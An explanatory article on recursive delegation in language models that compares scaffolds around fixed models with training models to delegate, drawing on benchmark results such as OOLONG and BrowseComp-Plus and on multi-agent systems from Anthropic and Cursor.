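# Recursive delegation in language models: built around a fixed model or trained into it

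## What is the choice between scaffolding and training?

In recursive delegation, a large language model splits a task, hands the parts to fresh copies of itself and combines their answers. The procedure is recursive because a copy may split its own part again. Developers can write a program that repeatedly calls an unchanged model, or they can train the model to split tasks, word the instructions and combine the answers better. They can also do both, and much of the confusion in the subject is about how the program and the training relate. Training may prepare a model to work with the program or aim to make the program unnecessary.

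### A task too long for one call

A language model is a neural network that receives text and produces text, and one round of this is a model call. The network processes text as tokens, pieces that average somewhat less than an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. Anthropic's developer page *Models overview* lists a context window of one million tokens for each current Claude model and a limit of 128,000 tokens on a single response.

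A task that breaks both limits is easy to construct. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from long lists of short items, with questions about each list as a whole. In one of the lists, the entries are themselves questions, of six types according to the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. An entry averages 39 tokens, and the longest lists run to four million tokens, so a list of that length holds about 100,000 entries. To count the entries that ask for a place, something has to read every one, because a search for the word "where" would miss questions like "What city hosted the games?"

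Even when a list fits in the window, a model can score much lower as the list gets longer. On the benchmark's synthetic tasks, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 85.6 out of 100 with lists of 8,000 tokens and 46.4 with lists of 128,000 tokens, although 128,000 tokens is less than half of its window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) calls this kind of decline "context rot". Bertsch and colleagues also gave models the correct label for every entry, which raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models therefore lost most of their points in finding the relevant entries and adding them up, rather than in classifying them. An ordinary computer program can do the adding without error.

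A program like this, wrapped around a model, is called a scaffold (many papers write "harness"). *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a scaffold as an external procedure that calls a model many times and keeps state across the calls. A scaffold may also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. A fixed model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, are not changed to suit the scaffold. To do the count, a scaffold could keep the list in a file, split it into 40 parts of about 2,500 questions, call the model once on each part and add up the results. The common alternative is compaction, in which the scaffold repeatedly summarises what the model has read so far, but the count is lost if a summary drops entries.

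An agent is a model that works through a series of actions and observations, and its trajectory is the record of them. An agent delegates when it hands a sub-task to another model call, which becomes its sub-agent. The agent that receives the user's task is the root agent. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context and sees only what the agent above it passes on. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as an execution tree, with the root agent at the top and each sub-agent below the agent that started it. In the example, the tree has one root and 40 sub-agents. If each sub-agent handed five batches of 500 questions to sub-agents of its own, the tree would gain a layer of 200 agents below them.

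Recursion depth is the number of layers below the root. It is 0 when the root agent works alone, 1 with the 40 sub-agents, and 2 with the batches of 500. Zhang and colleagues also count from 0, as do Gandhi and colleagues, but *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) assigns depth 1 to a system that does not divide the task, so its "maximum depth 3" allows two layers of division.

### Two ways to train

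Training changes the model's weights, and two kinds matter for delegation. Imitation training, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning, takes recorded trajectories, usually from a stronger system, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the same steps. In the counting example, the records might come from a larger model that split the list sensibly, wrote clear instructions and added up the results. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the weights to make the choices that earned higher rewards more likely. In symbols, it looks for weights that maximise the expected value of R(τ), where τ is a trajectory the model produced and R(τ) is its reward.

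*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this field, gives the usual case for reinforcement learning. Paying people to write complete records of good work on long tasks is very expensive, and records from another model are limited by that model's ability. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the outcome. For example, the benchmark scores a numerical answer as 0.75 raised to the power of its error, so a count that is off by one scores 0.75 and one that is off by five scores about 0.24. Gandhi and colleagues used this kind of partial credit as a training reward. The weakness of the method is that a score gives little information about which of the many steps went wrong in a run with, say, 40 sub-agents.

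### Four designs

Possible systems fall roughly on a spectrum, from those in which people have made every decision about how to divide the task to those in which no outside program divides it.

The hand-written workflow is at one end. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses "workflow" for a system that runs models and tools through predefined code paths. For the count, an engineer picks the size of the parts, writes one prompt for all 40 calls and adds the results in a line of code. Bertsch and colleagues concede that a program like this could in theory solve all their synthetic tasks by calling a model on each entry and tallying the labels. The program would be less useful on the other half of their benchmark, transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, because players may discuss one spell for many turns or go back and revise what happened, so there is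 no obviously safe place to split the text. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks where nobody can predict the steps.

In the next kind of scaffold, a fixed model chooses its own delegations. The program supplies a function for starting a sub-agent, and the model writes the calls to it. In *ReDel*, Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2024) contrast this with the more usual arrangement, in which a person defines a static graph of agents in advance. Given the list of questions, the root agent might print the first few entries, choose a batch size and write a loop. If the user then asked which person had posted the most questions about places since March, the agent would write a different loop, without an engineer changing the scaffold. The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues are the best-known scaffold of this type. The boundary between these scaffolds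 and workflows is not sharp. Anthropic calls it a workflow when a central model works out the sub-tasks and assigns them to worker models, because the code still fixes the overall pattern.

A third possibility is to keep that scaffold and train the model inside it. Gandhi and colleagues argue that developers have typically not trained their models to judge when delegation is useful, write good sub-tasks or combine the results. Their recursive agent optimization is one method for teaching these skills. In the example, a model might learn to use batches of 500 because larger batches led to miscounts and lower rewards, or to ask each sub-agent for just a number instead of a paragraph. The trained model still needs the scaffold when it runs, because the list is four million tokens long and training hasn't enlarged the model's context window.

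The furthest alternative to scaffolding is to train a model to do without it. Gai and colleagues call a base model M inside a scaffold A a "teacher", written A[M]. Each run of the teacher leaves a trace, the full sequence of calls and answers. A "student" model trains on these traces, and it has internalised the scaffold if it can match the teacher's accuracy in a single run without one. (Iterated amplification, an older proposal from AI alignment research, also trains a model to reproduce the answers of a larger system built out of copies of it.) Internalisation can replace delegation only where the whole task fits into one run, and the count over 100,000 questions does not fit. The student would have to read the whole list and keep the tally in its own output, but the list is four times too long for the context window, and even two tokens of working per question would exceed the limit on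 a response.

### Two meanings of "learned into the model"

People who say that delegation will be "learned into the model" may mean that the model will learn to use a scaffold or that it will learn to do the scaffold's work. The survey by Sang and colleagues shows how easily the two meanings are confused. It describes a shift from "pipeline-based" systems to "model-native" ones, whose abilities training has "internalized". In the survey's notation, a pipeline-based agent's action is a = f(π), where π is the model's policy, its rule for producing the next output, and f is the handcrafted program that constrains it. A model-native agent has no f, so its policy is just π.

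By that definition, nothing should remain outside the model. Yet the survey's model-native examples include research agents that search the web and MemAct, a system in which the model learns to call a tool that manages its context. Some program outside the model has to run a tool's code. Training changed π in these systems, but they still use a version of f. Gai and colleagues use "internalize" only for cases where the scaffold is gone, which is the more useful sense of the word.

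The choice between scaffolding and training affects what an experiment can show. A model that does well after training inside a scaffold may simply have learned to use sub-agents better, so its results are not evidence that it could do the task alone. Similarly, a student model's failure to match its scaffolded teacher is not evidence against teaching models to delegate. The term "scaffolding" also has another meaning. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "training-time scaffolding" for hints and strategies that a teacher model adds to the prompts during training and that are absent at evaluation, not for a program that delegates.

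### The four-way comparison

The experiments differ in whether the model does the task inside a delegating scaffold and whether it was trained to delegate.

| | No delegation during the task | Delegating scaffold during the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed model** | Fixed model alone: one agent handles the whole list | Fixed model in the scaffold: sub-agents count the parts, with weights unchanged |
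| **Trained model** | Trained model alone: one agent handles the whole list after training | Trained model in the scaffold: sub-agents count the parts after training |

To illustrate what each pair of cells can show, suppose the fixed model solves 40 of 100 counting tasks alone and 55 in the scaffold, while the trained model solves 50 alone and 75 in the scaffold.

The score rises from 40 to 55 because of the scaffold, since the weights are the same in both cases. This increase includes the effect of extra computation, because 40 sub-agents usually do more work than one agent. Careful experimenters therefore report how much computation they used as well as the score.

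With the scaffold present, training raises the score from 55 to 75. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison by running an eight-billion-parameter model in their scaffold before and after imitation training. Some of such a gain may be unrelated to delegation, because training can make a model better at following instructions or writing code in general. If the same trained model also improves from 40 to 50 without the scaffold, as shown in the left-hand column, then ten of the 20 points are general improvement, and the other ten appear only when the model can delegate.

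Gandhi and colleagues mainly compare the two cells in the bottom row. They used reinforcement learning to train one agent to work alone, which scored 50, and another to delegate, which scored 75. This is a fair test of which kind of agent is worth training, and a harder one than comparing a trained system with an untrained one. But this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the 25-point lead a fixed model would have gained from the scaffold without training.

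The test of internalisation compares the fixed model in the scaffold, which scores 55, with the trained model alone, which scores 50. Gai and colleagues make this comparison. Here the trained model does not match the scaffolded one, although training raised its score without the scaffold from 40 to 50. The largest gain, from 40 for the fixed model alone to 75 for the trained model in the scaffold, is the least informative because it combines the effects of training and scaffolding.

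The table leaves out two complications. "Trained model alone" may refer to the same weights that ran in the scaffold, to weights that learned to work alone, or to a student model that learned from the scaffold's traces. Only testing the first separates general improvement from skill at delegating. "Alone" is also a matter of degree. The single agent in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments still runs Python code in a loop, as does a recursive language model at depth 0, whereas the student model of Gai and colleagues has only its own continuous output to work with.

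### From hand-written plans to recursion without training

Solving problems by splitting them is a much older idea than language models. Prasad and colleagues place their work in a tradition that includes hierarchical task networks, planning programs of the 1990s that broke tasks down using a library of hand-written plans. Language models made the library unnecessary, since they can write a plausible plan for almost any household or office task. Early systems that planned with language models generated a plan once and then carried out its steps in order, so the whole task could fail if one step proved too hard.

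ADaPT, from November 2023, splits a task only when the model fails to complete it directly. A fixed controller program first gives the whole task to an "executor", a model that acts step by step. If the executor reports failure, the controller prompts a "planner" model for a short plan, usually of three to five steps, joined by AND (all must succeed) or OR (one is enough). It then applies the same procedure to each step, until it reaches a maximum depth. The model writes the sub-tasks, but a rule in the controller determines when to split. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk and the executor fails at the step of finding a mug, the planner can split that step into looking on the countertop or in the cabinet. Prasad and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5 on TextCraft, a text game in which players craft items whose ingredients may need crafting too. ADaPT succeeded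 in 52% of games, against 27% for a system that planned once and 19% for the executor alone.

*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) dropped the rule and had the model decide when to delegate by following worked examples in the prompt. As the model writes, it can produce a marker that pauses it and starts a child run from the last line it wrote. The child works separately and returns only what it prints at the end, and then the parent continues. With GPT-3.5, THREAD scored 93.5% on TextCraft, against 52.5% for ADaPT in the same comparison. With the much smaller Llama-3-8b, it scored 92%, against 23.5%. The examples still gave the model a good deal of human help, since people wrote them separately for each setting and included successful splitting at several depths.

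ReDel, from August 2024, also gives the model no examples, just a task and a delegation function. Zhu and colleagues tested it on FanOutQA, a set of questions that require facts from many Wikipedia articles, and had another model judge the answers. Delegation raised GPT-4o's score from 0.394 to 0.494 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.077 to 0.087. ADaPT, THREAD and ReDel all left the model's weights unchanged, so their results belong in the top row of the table. GPT-3.5-turbo's much smaller gain from the same delegation function may help explain why researchers went on to training.

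## How does a recursive scaffold work around a fixed model?

THREAD and ReDel let a fixed model decide when to delegate, but the root agent still begins by reading the whole prompt, so it could not start on a list of four million tokens. Zhang and colleagues introduced recursive language models in a December 2025 paper, which they revised in May 2026. Their scaffold keeps the prompt out of the root agent's context window, and the agent works on it through code, much as a programmer works on a file too big to open.

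### The algorithm

Suppose a user submits the list of 100,000 questions and wants to know how many have a place as their answer. The scaffold starts a Python session and stores the whole prompt there as a variable, `context`. It also adds a function, `llm_query`, that sends text to a model and returns the reply. The session lasts for the whole run, so a variable from one turn is still there in the next.

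The scaffold then calls the root model, which receives only a description of the variable: its length, a short prefix and how to reach the rest. The model replies with code, perhaps just a line to print a few entries. The scaffold runs the code, adds it to the model's history along with a shortened version of whatever it printed, and calls the model again. This continues until the code sets a variable named `Final`, whose contents the scaffold returns to the user. For the count, the code might look like this, where `batches_of` is a short function that the model wrote earlier to cut the list into groups of 500 lines:

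```
total = 0
for batch in batches_of(context, 500):
    reply = llm_query("How many of these ask for a place? " + batch)
    total = total + int(reply)
Final = total
```

The loop makes 200 calls, each to a sub-agent that reads 500 questions, about 20,000 tokens, and returns a number. The root agent never reads the list, and it sees the 200 replies only if it prints them.

Zhang and colleagues consider shortening printed output essential, because it forces the model to keep long text in variables. Shortening also determines how long a run can last. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds c tokens to the history, the root agent has at most K/c turns. GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens would allow 68 turns of 4,000 tokens each, and the code in each turn could make any number of calls.

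Most of the experiments use depth 1, where a sub-agent is an ordinary model call without its own Python session. At depth 0, the root agent has a Python session but no function for calling a model.

The model has to learn all this from its instructions. The system prompt describes the session, strongly encourages the model to use sub-agents, and gives each sub-agent's input limit of about 500,000 characters. It also contains worked examples, such as code that goes through a book section by section and keeps notes. The model chooses how to divide each task, but it has human-written examples of sensible divisions to follow.

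### A similar scaffold that can do much less

Zhang and colleagues contrast their algorithm with a second one that has nearly the same components. Both can run code, search outside sources and call sub-agents.

The second algorithm starts by putting the user's prompt into the model's history, so the prompt can't be longer than the context window. When the history fills up, the scaffold has to compact it. A recursive language model instead keeps the prompt in a variable named `context`, so code can search the text, cut it up and pass pieces on without the root model reading them.

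The two algorithms also finish differently. In the second, the model types out its answer, so the answer can't be longer than the window. A recursive language model can return a variable that code has filled. In one test run, a question called for every pair of users who met a certain condition. The model found 131 such users, who form 8,515 pairs, and its code listed the pairs in a few thousandths of a second. (The model in that run, Qwen3-Coder, later ignored the variable and typed out a wrong answer, so the option is useful only to a model that takes it.)

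According to Zhang and colleagues, the most important difference is where the sub-calls happen. The second algorithm treats running code and calling a sub-agent as separate actions. Its code can't call a model, so the root agent has to write out every delegation itself. In a recursive language model, code can call a model like any other function, so a loop can repeat the call.

### Why a loop can make so many more calls

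The difference is greatest in tasks that require comparing items with each other. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) classify tasks by how the number of small checks grows with the number of documents, N. Finding one fact takes at most N checks, one for each document. Finding every contradiction generally means checking all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of documents. That is 4,950 checks for 100 documents and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the collection roughly quadruples the work.

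A recursive language model can use two nested loops to make a model call for each pair of documents. The code is a few lines long whether there are 100 documents or 10,000, so the root agent writes about the same number of tokens even as the number of calls grows with the square of the number of documents.

An agent that writes out each delegation uses tokens for every one. If an instruction such as "compare document 17 with document 58" takes 50 tokens with its formatting, the 4,950 comparisons take 247,500 tokens and nearly fill GPT-5's window. The 19,900 comparisons would take almost a million. A window of K tokens has room for at most K/t delegations of t tokens each, however large the input is. Compaction would let the agent continue past this limit, but the agent would still have to write all those tokens, and its summaries would have to record which pairs it had already compared.

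Each call the loop makes still costs money. Comparing every pair of entries in a list of 100,000 would take about five billion calls, which would cost $500,000 at a hundredth of a cent each.

Many questions about pairs don't need so many calls. Zhang and colleagues built OOLONG-Pairs from the lists of questions that Bertsch and colleagues had used. A typical task is to list all pairs of users who have each asked at least one question about a place or a number. The answer can grow with the square of the input, but a model needs to label each question only once, and ordinary code can then form the pairs. The Qwen3-Coder run did this, labelling 787 questions in batches of 100. A high score on OOLONG-Pairs therefore shows that a system can label entries reliably and produce a very long answer, but it is weak evidence that the system can manage a quadratic number of sub-agents.

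### GPT-5 with and without the scaffold

The main experiments of Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root agent and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-agents, on four tests:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens long.
- BrowseComp-Plus has research questions whose answers depend on several documents. Each of the 150 questions came with 1,000 documents, or six to 11 million tokens.
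- OOLONG has 50 questions about lists of 131,000 tokens.
- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions about lists of 32,000 tokens. The score, called F1, combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the answer lists.

The compaction agent in the comparison used the small GPT-5-nano to summarise and GPT-5 to answer. The comparison also included two coding agents, which are scaffolds for programming work. These were the open-source OpenCode, running GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1. Both received the input as a file, which gave them something like the handle on the prompt. The table gives scores out of 100, with average cost per question in brackets.

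| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-5 | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
| Recursive scaffold, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
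| Recursive scaffold, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

Plain GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in its context window, and some CodeQA inputs didn't fit either. Some of the scaffold's lead on these two tests comes from being able to attempt the questions. The OOLONG-Pairs lists take up only about an eighth of the window, yet plain GPT-5 still scored almost zero, so the window's size doesn't explain that result.

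The comparison with the coding agents is much closer. OpenCode scored higher than the depth-1 scaffold on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus and four points lower on OOLONG, where four points amount to about two questions. Only on OOLONG-Pairs was the recursive scaffold far ahead. (Allowing sub-agents to delegate in turn raised GPT-5's score there further, though it did not help every model.)

The scaffold can also be cheap for the amount of text involved. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would cost $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents for one BrowseComp-Plus question, while the depth-1 scaffold averaged $0.99. In one of these questions, the task was to name the winner of the beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The root agent searched the 1,000 documents for words such as "festival", and for "La Union", a Philippine province it had guessed. It found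 a promising article, called a sub-agent to get the winner's name and used two more calls to check the answer. The run cost about eight cents, although the documents totaled 8.3 million tokens.

### What the code contributes and what the sub-agents contribute

The depth-0 results roughly separate the effect of the code environment from that of the sub-agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, the code environment alone raised GPT-5's score from 0 to 88.0. Adding sub-agents raised it another 3.3 points and more than doubled the average cost. CodeQA shows the same pattern: the code environment added 34 points and the sub-agents added four. In tasks like these, the relevant text is a small part of the whole, and a keyword search can often find it.

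On OOLONG, by contrast, keyword searches are unreliable, so an agent without sub-agents has to read the entries itself or use crude rules. Adding the code environment alone lowered GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 36.0, and adding sub-agents then raised it to 56.0.

On OOLONG-Pairs, the plain model scored 0.1. Adding code raised the score to 43.9, and adding sub-agents as well raised it to 58.0. About three-quarters of the gain came without delegation. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues designed the test to need dense, pair-by-pair processing, but it makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in writing out thousands of pairs. The sub-agents still added 14 points while halving the cost, presumably because GPT-5-mini did much of the reading.

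The coding agents' low scores on this test support the same conclusion. OpenCode could run code on a file, as the depth-0 agent could on its variable, but OpenCode scored 4.8 and the depth-0 agent scored 43.9. One likely reason is that a coding agent normally writes out its final reply, whereas the depth-0 agent can return a variable. The experiments don't isolate this difference, so this explanation is a guess.

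Another comparison shows that sub-agents are little use unless the root agent's code can pass the prompt to them. CodeAct is an earlier kind of agent that acts by writing Python, with the user's prompt in its context window. Zhang and colleagues gave one version a function for calling sub-agents from its code. With GPT-5, this version scored 24.0 on CodeQA, no better than the plain model, and zero on BrowseComp-Plus, where the prompt was again too long. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 28.4, less than half the depth-1 scaffold's score, at more than three times the cost.

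These contributions also depend on the model. With Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, sub-agents raised the scores on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs by about five points each, but they lowered the CodeQA score from 66.0 to 56.0 and made almost no difference on BrowseComp-Plus. So the evidence that delegation helps beyond giving a model a code environment comes mainly from tasks that require reading and interpreting nearly every entry.

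### Short prompts and expensive runs

The scaffold helps most reliably on long prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on inputs from about 8,000 tokens to about a million, and the scaffold consistently beat the plain model only beyond about 16,000. In the December version of their paper, they reported that the plain model did slightly better on short inputs. The root agent could always pass the whole prompt to a single model call and return the reply, but in practice it takes extra steps and can make a mistake at any of them. A developer could avoid this problem by sending short prompts straight to the model.

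Costs also vary widely between runs. The median run of the scaffold with GPT-5 was cheaper than the median plain call, but some runs cost far more than any plain call. At depth 1 on OOLONG, the average cost was $0.43 and the standard deviation was $0.85, so a few runs must have been much more expensive than the rest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high costs to runs in which the model struggled to find an answer and kept going.

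The slowest runs also took an extremely long time, mainly because the scaffold made its sub-calls one after another. Making them in parallel would save time but not money. The algorithm doesn't limit the number of calls, and Zhang and colleagues leave runaway costs to future work. Anyone using the scaffold in a product would need to set a spending limit, and some runs would then end without an answer.

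### Results with newer models

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its scores are a poor guide to what a fixed model can now do in the scaffold. The relative contributions of code and sub-agents may also have changed.

The clearest newer evidence comes from *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026). The paper mainly studies training, but it also tests models without that training on eight benchmarks, most with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model from 2026, averaged 30.5 alone, 36.5 with a code environment and 46.1 when it could also call sub-agents, so on average the sub-agents added more than the code did. The gains were especially large on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent now had to search the full collection of about 100,000 documents. The corresponding scores were 0.0, 34.7 and 64.8.

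The benchmarks also included tasks from Singhal and colleagues, such as finding the contradictions in a million tokens of text. These test pairwise work better than OOLONG-Pairs does, because many of them actually require comparing documents. Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.9 alone, 12.4 with code and 19.1 with sub-agents. The scaffold more than doubled the score but was still far from solving the tasks, even though it can in theory compare every part of the text with every other part.

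On the benchmark with the shortest inputs, which average 31,000 tokens, the plain model scored 58.2 and the full scaffold scored 53.1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older and weaker model, did worse in the scaffold overall, averaging 22.6 alone, 16.1 with code and 15.3 with sub-agents. Strong models can also do worse. In the reproduction *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell from 86.6 to 60.0 at depth 1.

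Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in Prime Agent, a scaffold that builds on the same design and adds stored memories and messages between agents. On OOLONG-Pairs, Claude Opus 5 scored 92.9 in Prime Agent and 92.2 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1 in Prime Agent and 89.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The difference was much larger for GLM-5.2, which scored 87.4 in Prime Agent and 55.6 in Pi, an open-source coding agent.

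Claude Code scored 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs with Opus 4.1. Both the model and the scaffold have improved since then. According to Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, Claude Code and Codex now let a model call sub-agents from code. The recursive scaffold's advantage over coding agents may have shrunk partly because they adopted the same idea.

The Prime Agent results have no uncertainty intervals, so differences of one or two points mean little. They also include no scores for the models on their own. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab ran a more recent leading model, GPT-6 Astra, in the recursive scaffold, but its results appear only as a reference line in their graphs. Neither paper compares a leading model's scores on the same tasks with and without the scaffold, so the gain for the best models of 2026 could be much larger or smaller than it was for GPT-5.

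## When does dividing a task beat one long run?

Sub-agents raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score across eight benchmarks, but the model did better alone on the one with the shortest inputs. Even for a model that delegates well, whether splitting a task helps depends largely on whether one part needs another's results and whether every part needs all of the material.

### Total work and elapsed time

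Suppose one agent would need two hours for each of three jobs, and a root agent could split each job among four sub-agents. The root agent spends five minutes writing instructions and five minutes combining the results. Total work is the combined time that all the agents spend, and it roughly tracks cost. Elapsed time is how long the user waits.

Suppose a task is to list the directors of 12 companies, and each company takes ten minutes. Four sub-agents working in parallel, with three companies each, finish in half an hour. The user waits 40 minutes instead of 120, and total work rises only to 130 minutes.

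Another job is to follow a trail of 12 clues, again at ten minutes each, where each search needs the name found by the previous one. The sub-agents therefore have to work in turn. If the second, third and fourth each need five minutes to read the notes left for them, the job takes 145 minutes of work, and the user waits for all of it.

The last job is to revise a 12-chapter manual so that its chapters agree with each other. Reading the manual takes an hour, and revising takes five minutes per chapter. Each sub-agent must read the whole manual before revising its three chapters, so each works for 75 minutes.

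| Job | One agent: work and wait | Four sub-agents: total work | Four sub-agents: wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve companies (independent parts) | 120 min | 130 min | 40 min |
| Twelve clues (a chain) | 120 min | 145 min | 145 min |
| Twelve chapters (whole context needed) | 120 min | 310 min | 85 min |

More generally, let W be the total work and L the length of the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order. Then p agents need at least W/p or L, whichever is greater. For the companies, L is ten minutes, so more agents would cut the wait further. For the clues, L is the full two hours. For the manual, W grows with the number of agents. If reading takes R minutes and revising takes S, then p agents do pR + S minutes of work, and the wait is R + S/p, which never falls below R.

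This arithmetic assumes the answer is equally good either way. A sub-agent with a short context may make fewer mistakes, but the instructions it receives or the report it returns can leave out something that matters.

### Anthropic's research system

Broad web searches are much like the list of companies. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a product that divides them. A lead agent plans the research and saves its plan outside the context window, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several sub-agents, each with its own question. They search in parallel and send back their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to start more. Once the lead agent has enough findings, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

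On Anthropic's internal research tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, compared with a chat, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

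Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the task. The two effects are hard to separate because a single agent given four times as many tokens would soon have filled its context window, while dividing the work was a practical way to use the extra tokens.

Anthropic also warned that such systems were a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend on each other or need a shared context. It put most coding in this category.

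### Cursor's database

A year later, the code-editor company Cursor used large teams of agents, called swarms, for this kind of work. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how the swarms rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then ran a test suite of several million queries, which it had never mentioned to the agents, and counted the share that the new database answered correctly.

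In the swarm's recursive design, planner agents split the goal into parts and delegate them, and worker agents write the code. But the parts of a database depend on each other. For example, the code that stores a number and the code that sorts numbers must use the same definition of a number.

An earlier version of the swarm handled such dependencies badly. With Grok 4.5 in every role, its agents made more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, and Cursor paused the run. A single file accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts, and 1,173 agents had worked on it. Planners unaware of each other had also duplicated work, and the code included three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language.

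In the new version, planners make the design decisions before they delegate, record them in shared documents, and must ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. If two workers edit the same lines, a neutral agent merges the changes, and other agents review the work. With Grok 4.5, the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests. Across four combinations of models, the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of the tests within four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. Every run of the new swarm later reached 100%.

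Both versions had the same models and time, so the improvement came from the scaffold. In terms of the earlier example, the planners decided in advance what the chapters had to agree on, so workers no longer needed to read the whole manual.

Division also let Cursor use cheaper models for most of the work, whereas a single agent uses the same model, at the same price, for planning and routine work. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and over 90% in most. A swarm using only GPT-5.5 cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers.

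We can't tell from the experiment whether the swarm beat one long run. Cursor had Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each build the database alone, but it graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality. Lin suspects that swarms do well mainly because each agent's context stays free of irrelevant detail, and less because the agents work in parallel. That is plausible, but testing it would require properly grading a single agent's run.

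### What happens when the budgets are equal

*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a 2025 conference paper, reported effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents and asked whether adding agents might work like adding neurons to a network. But Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) points out that adding agents also changes each agent's context and the budget.

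*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) matched budgets across 180 configurations, covering four benchmarks and five ways of organising agents. Adding agents helped only on tasks that could be broken into parts, and it could seriously hurt performance on sequential tasks that required many tool calls. *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives figures that appear to come from the same study. Teams did as much as 80.8% better than a single agent on some tasks and 70% worse on others.

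Suppose the agents following the 12 clues share a fixed budget of 120 minutes. Instructions, notes and the final report take 25 minutes, which leaves time for only nine clues. One agent working alone would have followed all 12 in the same 120 minutes.

Mistakes can also build up. According to 虎嗅网, errors grew by a factor of up to 17.2 when agents worked independently, but by about 4.4 when a central agent checked the results. This favours tree-shaped systems in which a root agent sees every answer, provided it checks them. None of these figures is a precise guide to a new task, because the study's formula for predicting performance explains only about half the variation (R² = 0.524).

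Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that, by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, a team of four agents needs about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore uses half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they run at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time. In Ord's formula, n agents perform as well as one agent given n^λ times as many tokens as each of them uses. Ten agents match one agent with three to five times the tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If λ were 1, dividing the work would take no extra tokens. On these estimates, a team costs more than one agent, and the extra money is worth spending only when the user is in a hurry.

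Tasks vary around that average, and hunting for software bugs suits division unusually well. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for bugs in 15 open-source projects and discussed their findings on a shared forum. Researchers compared this group with agents that searched assigned areas without communicating. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 bugs using about 27 million output tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using about 6.5 million, according to the writer 冷眸 in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026).

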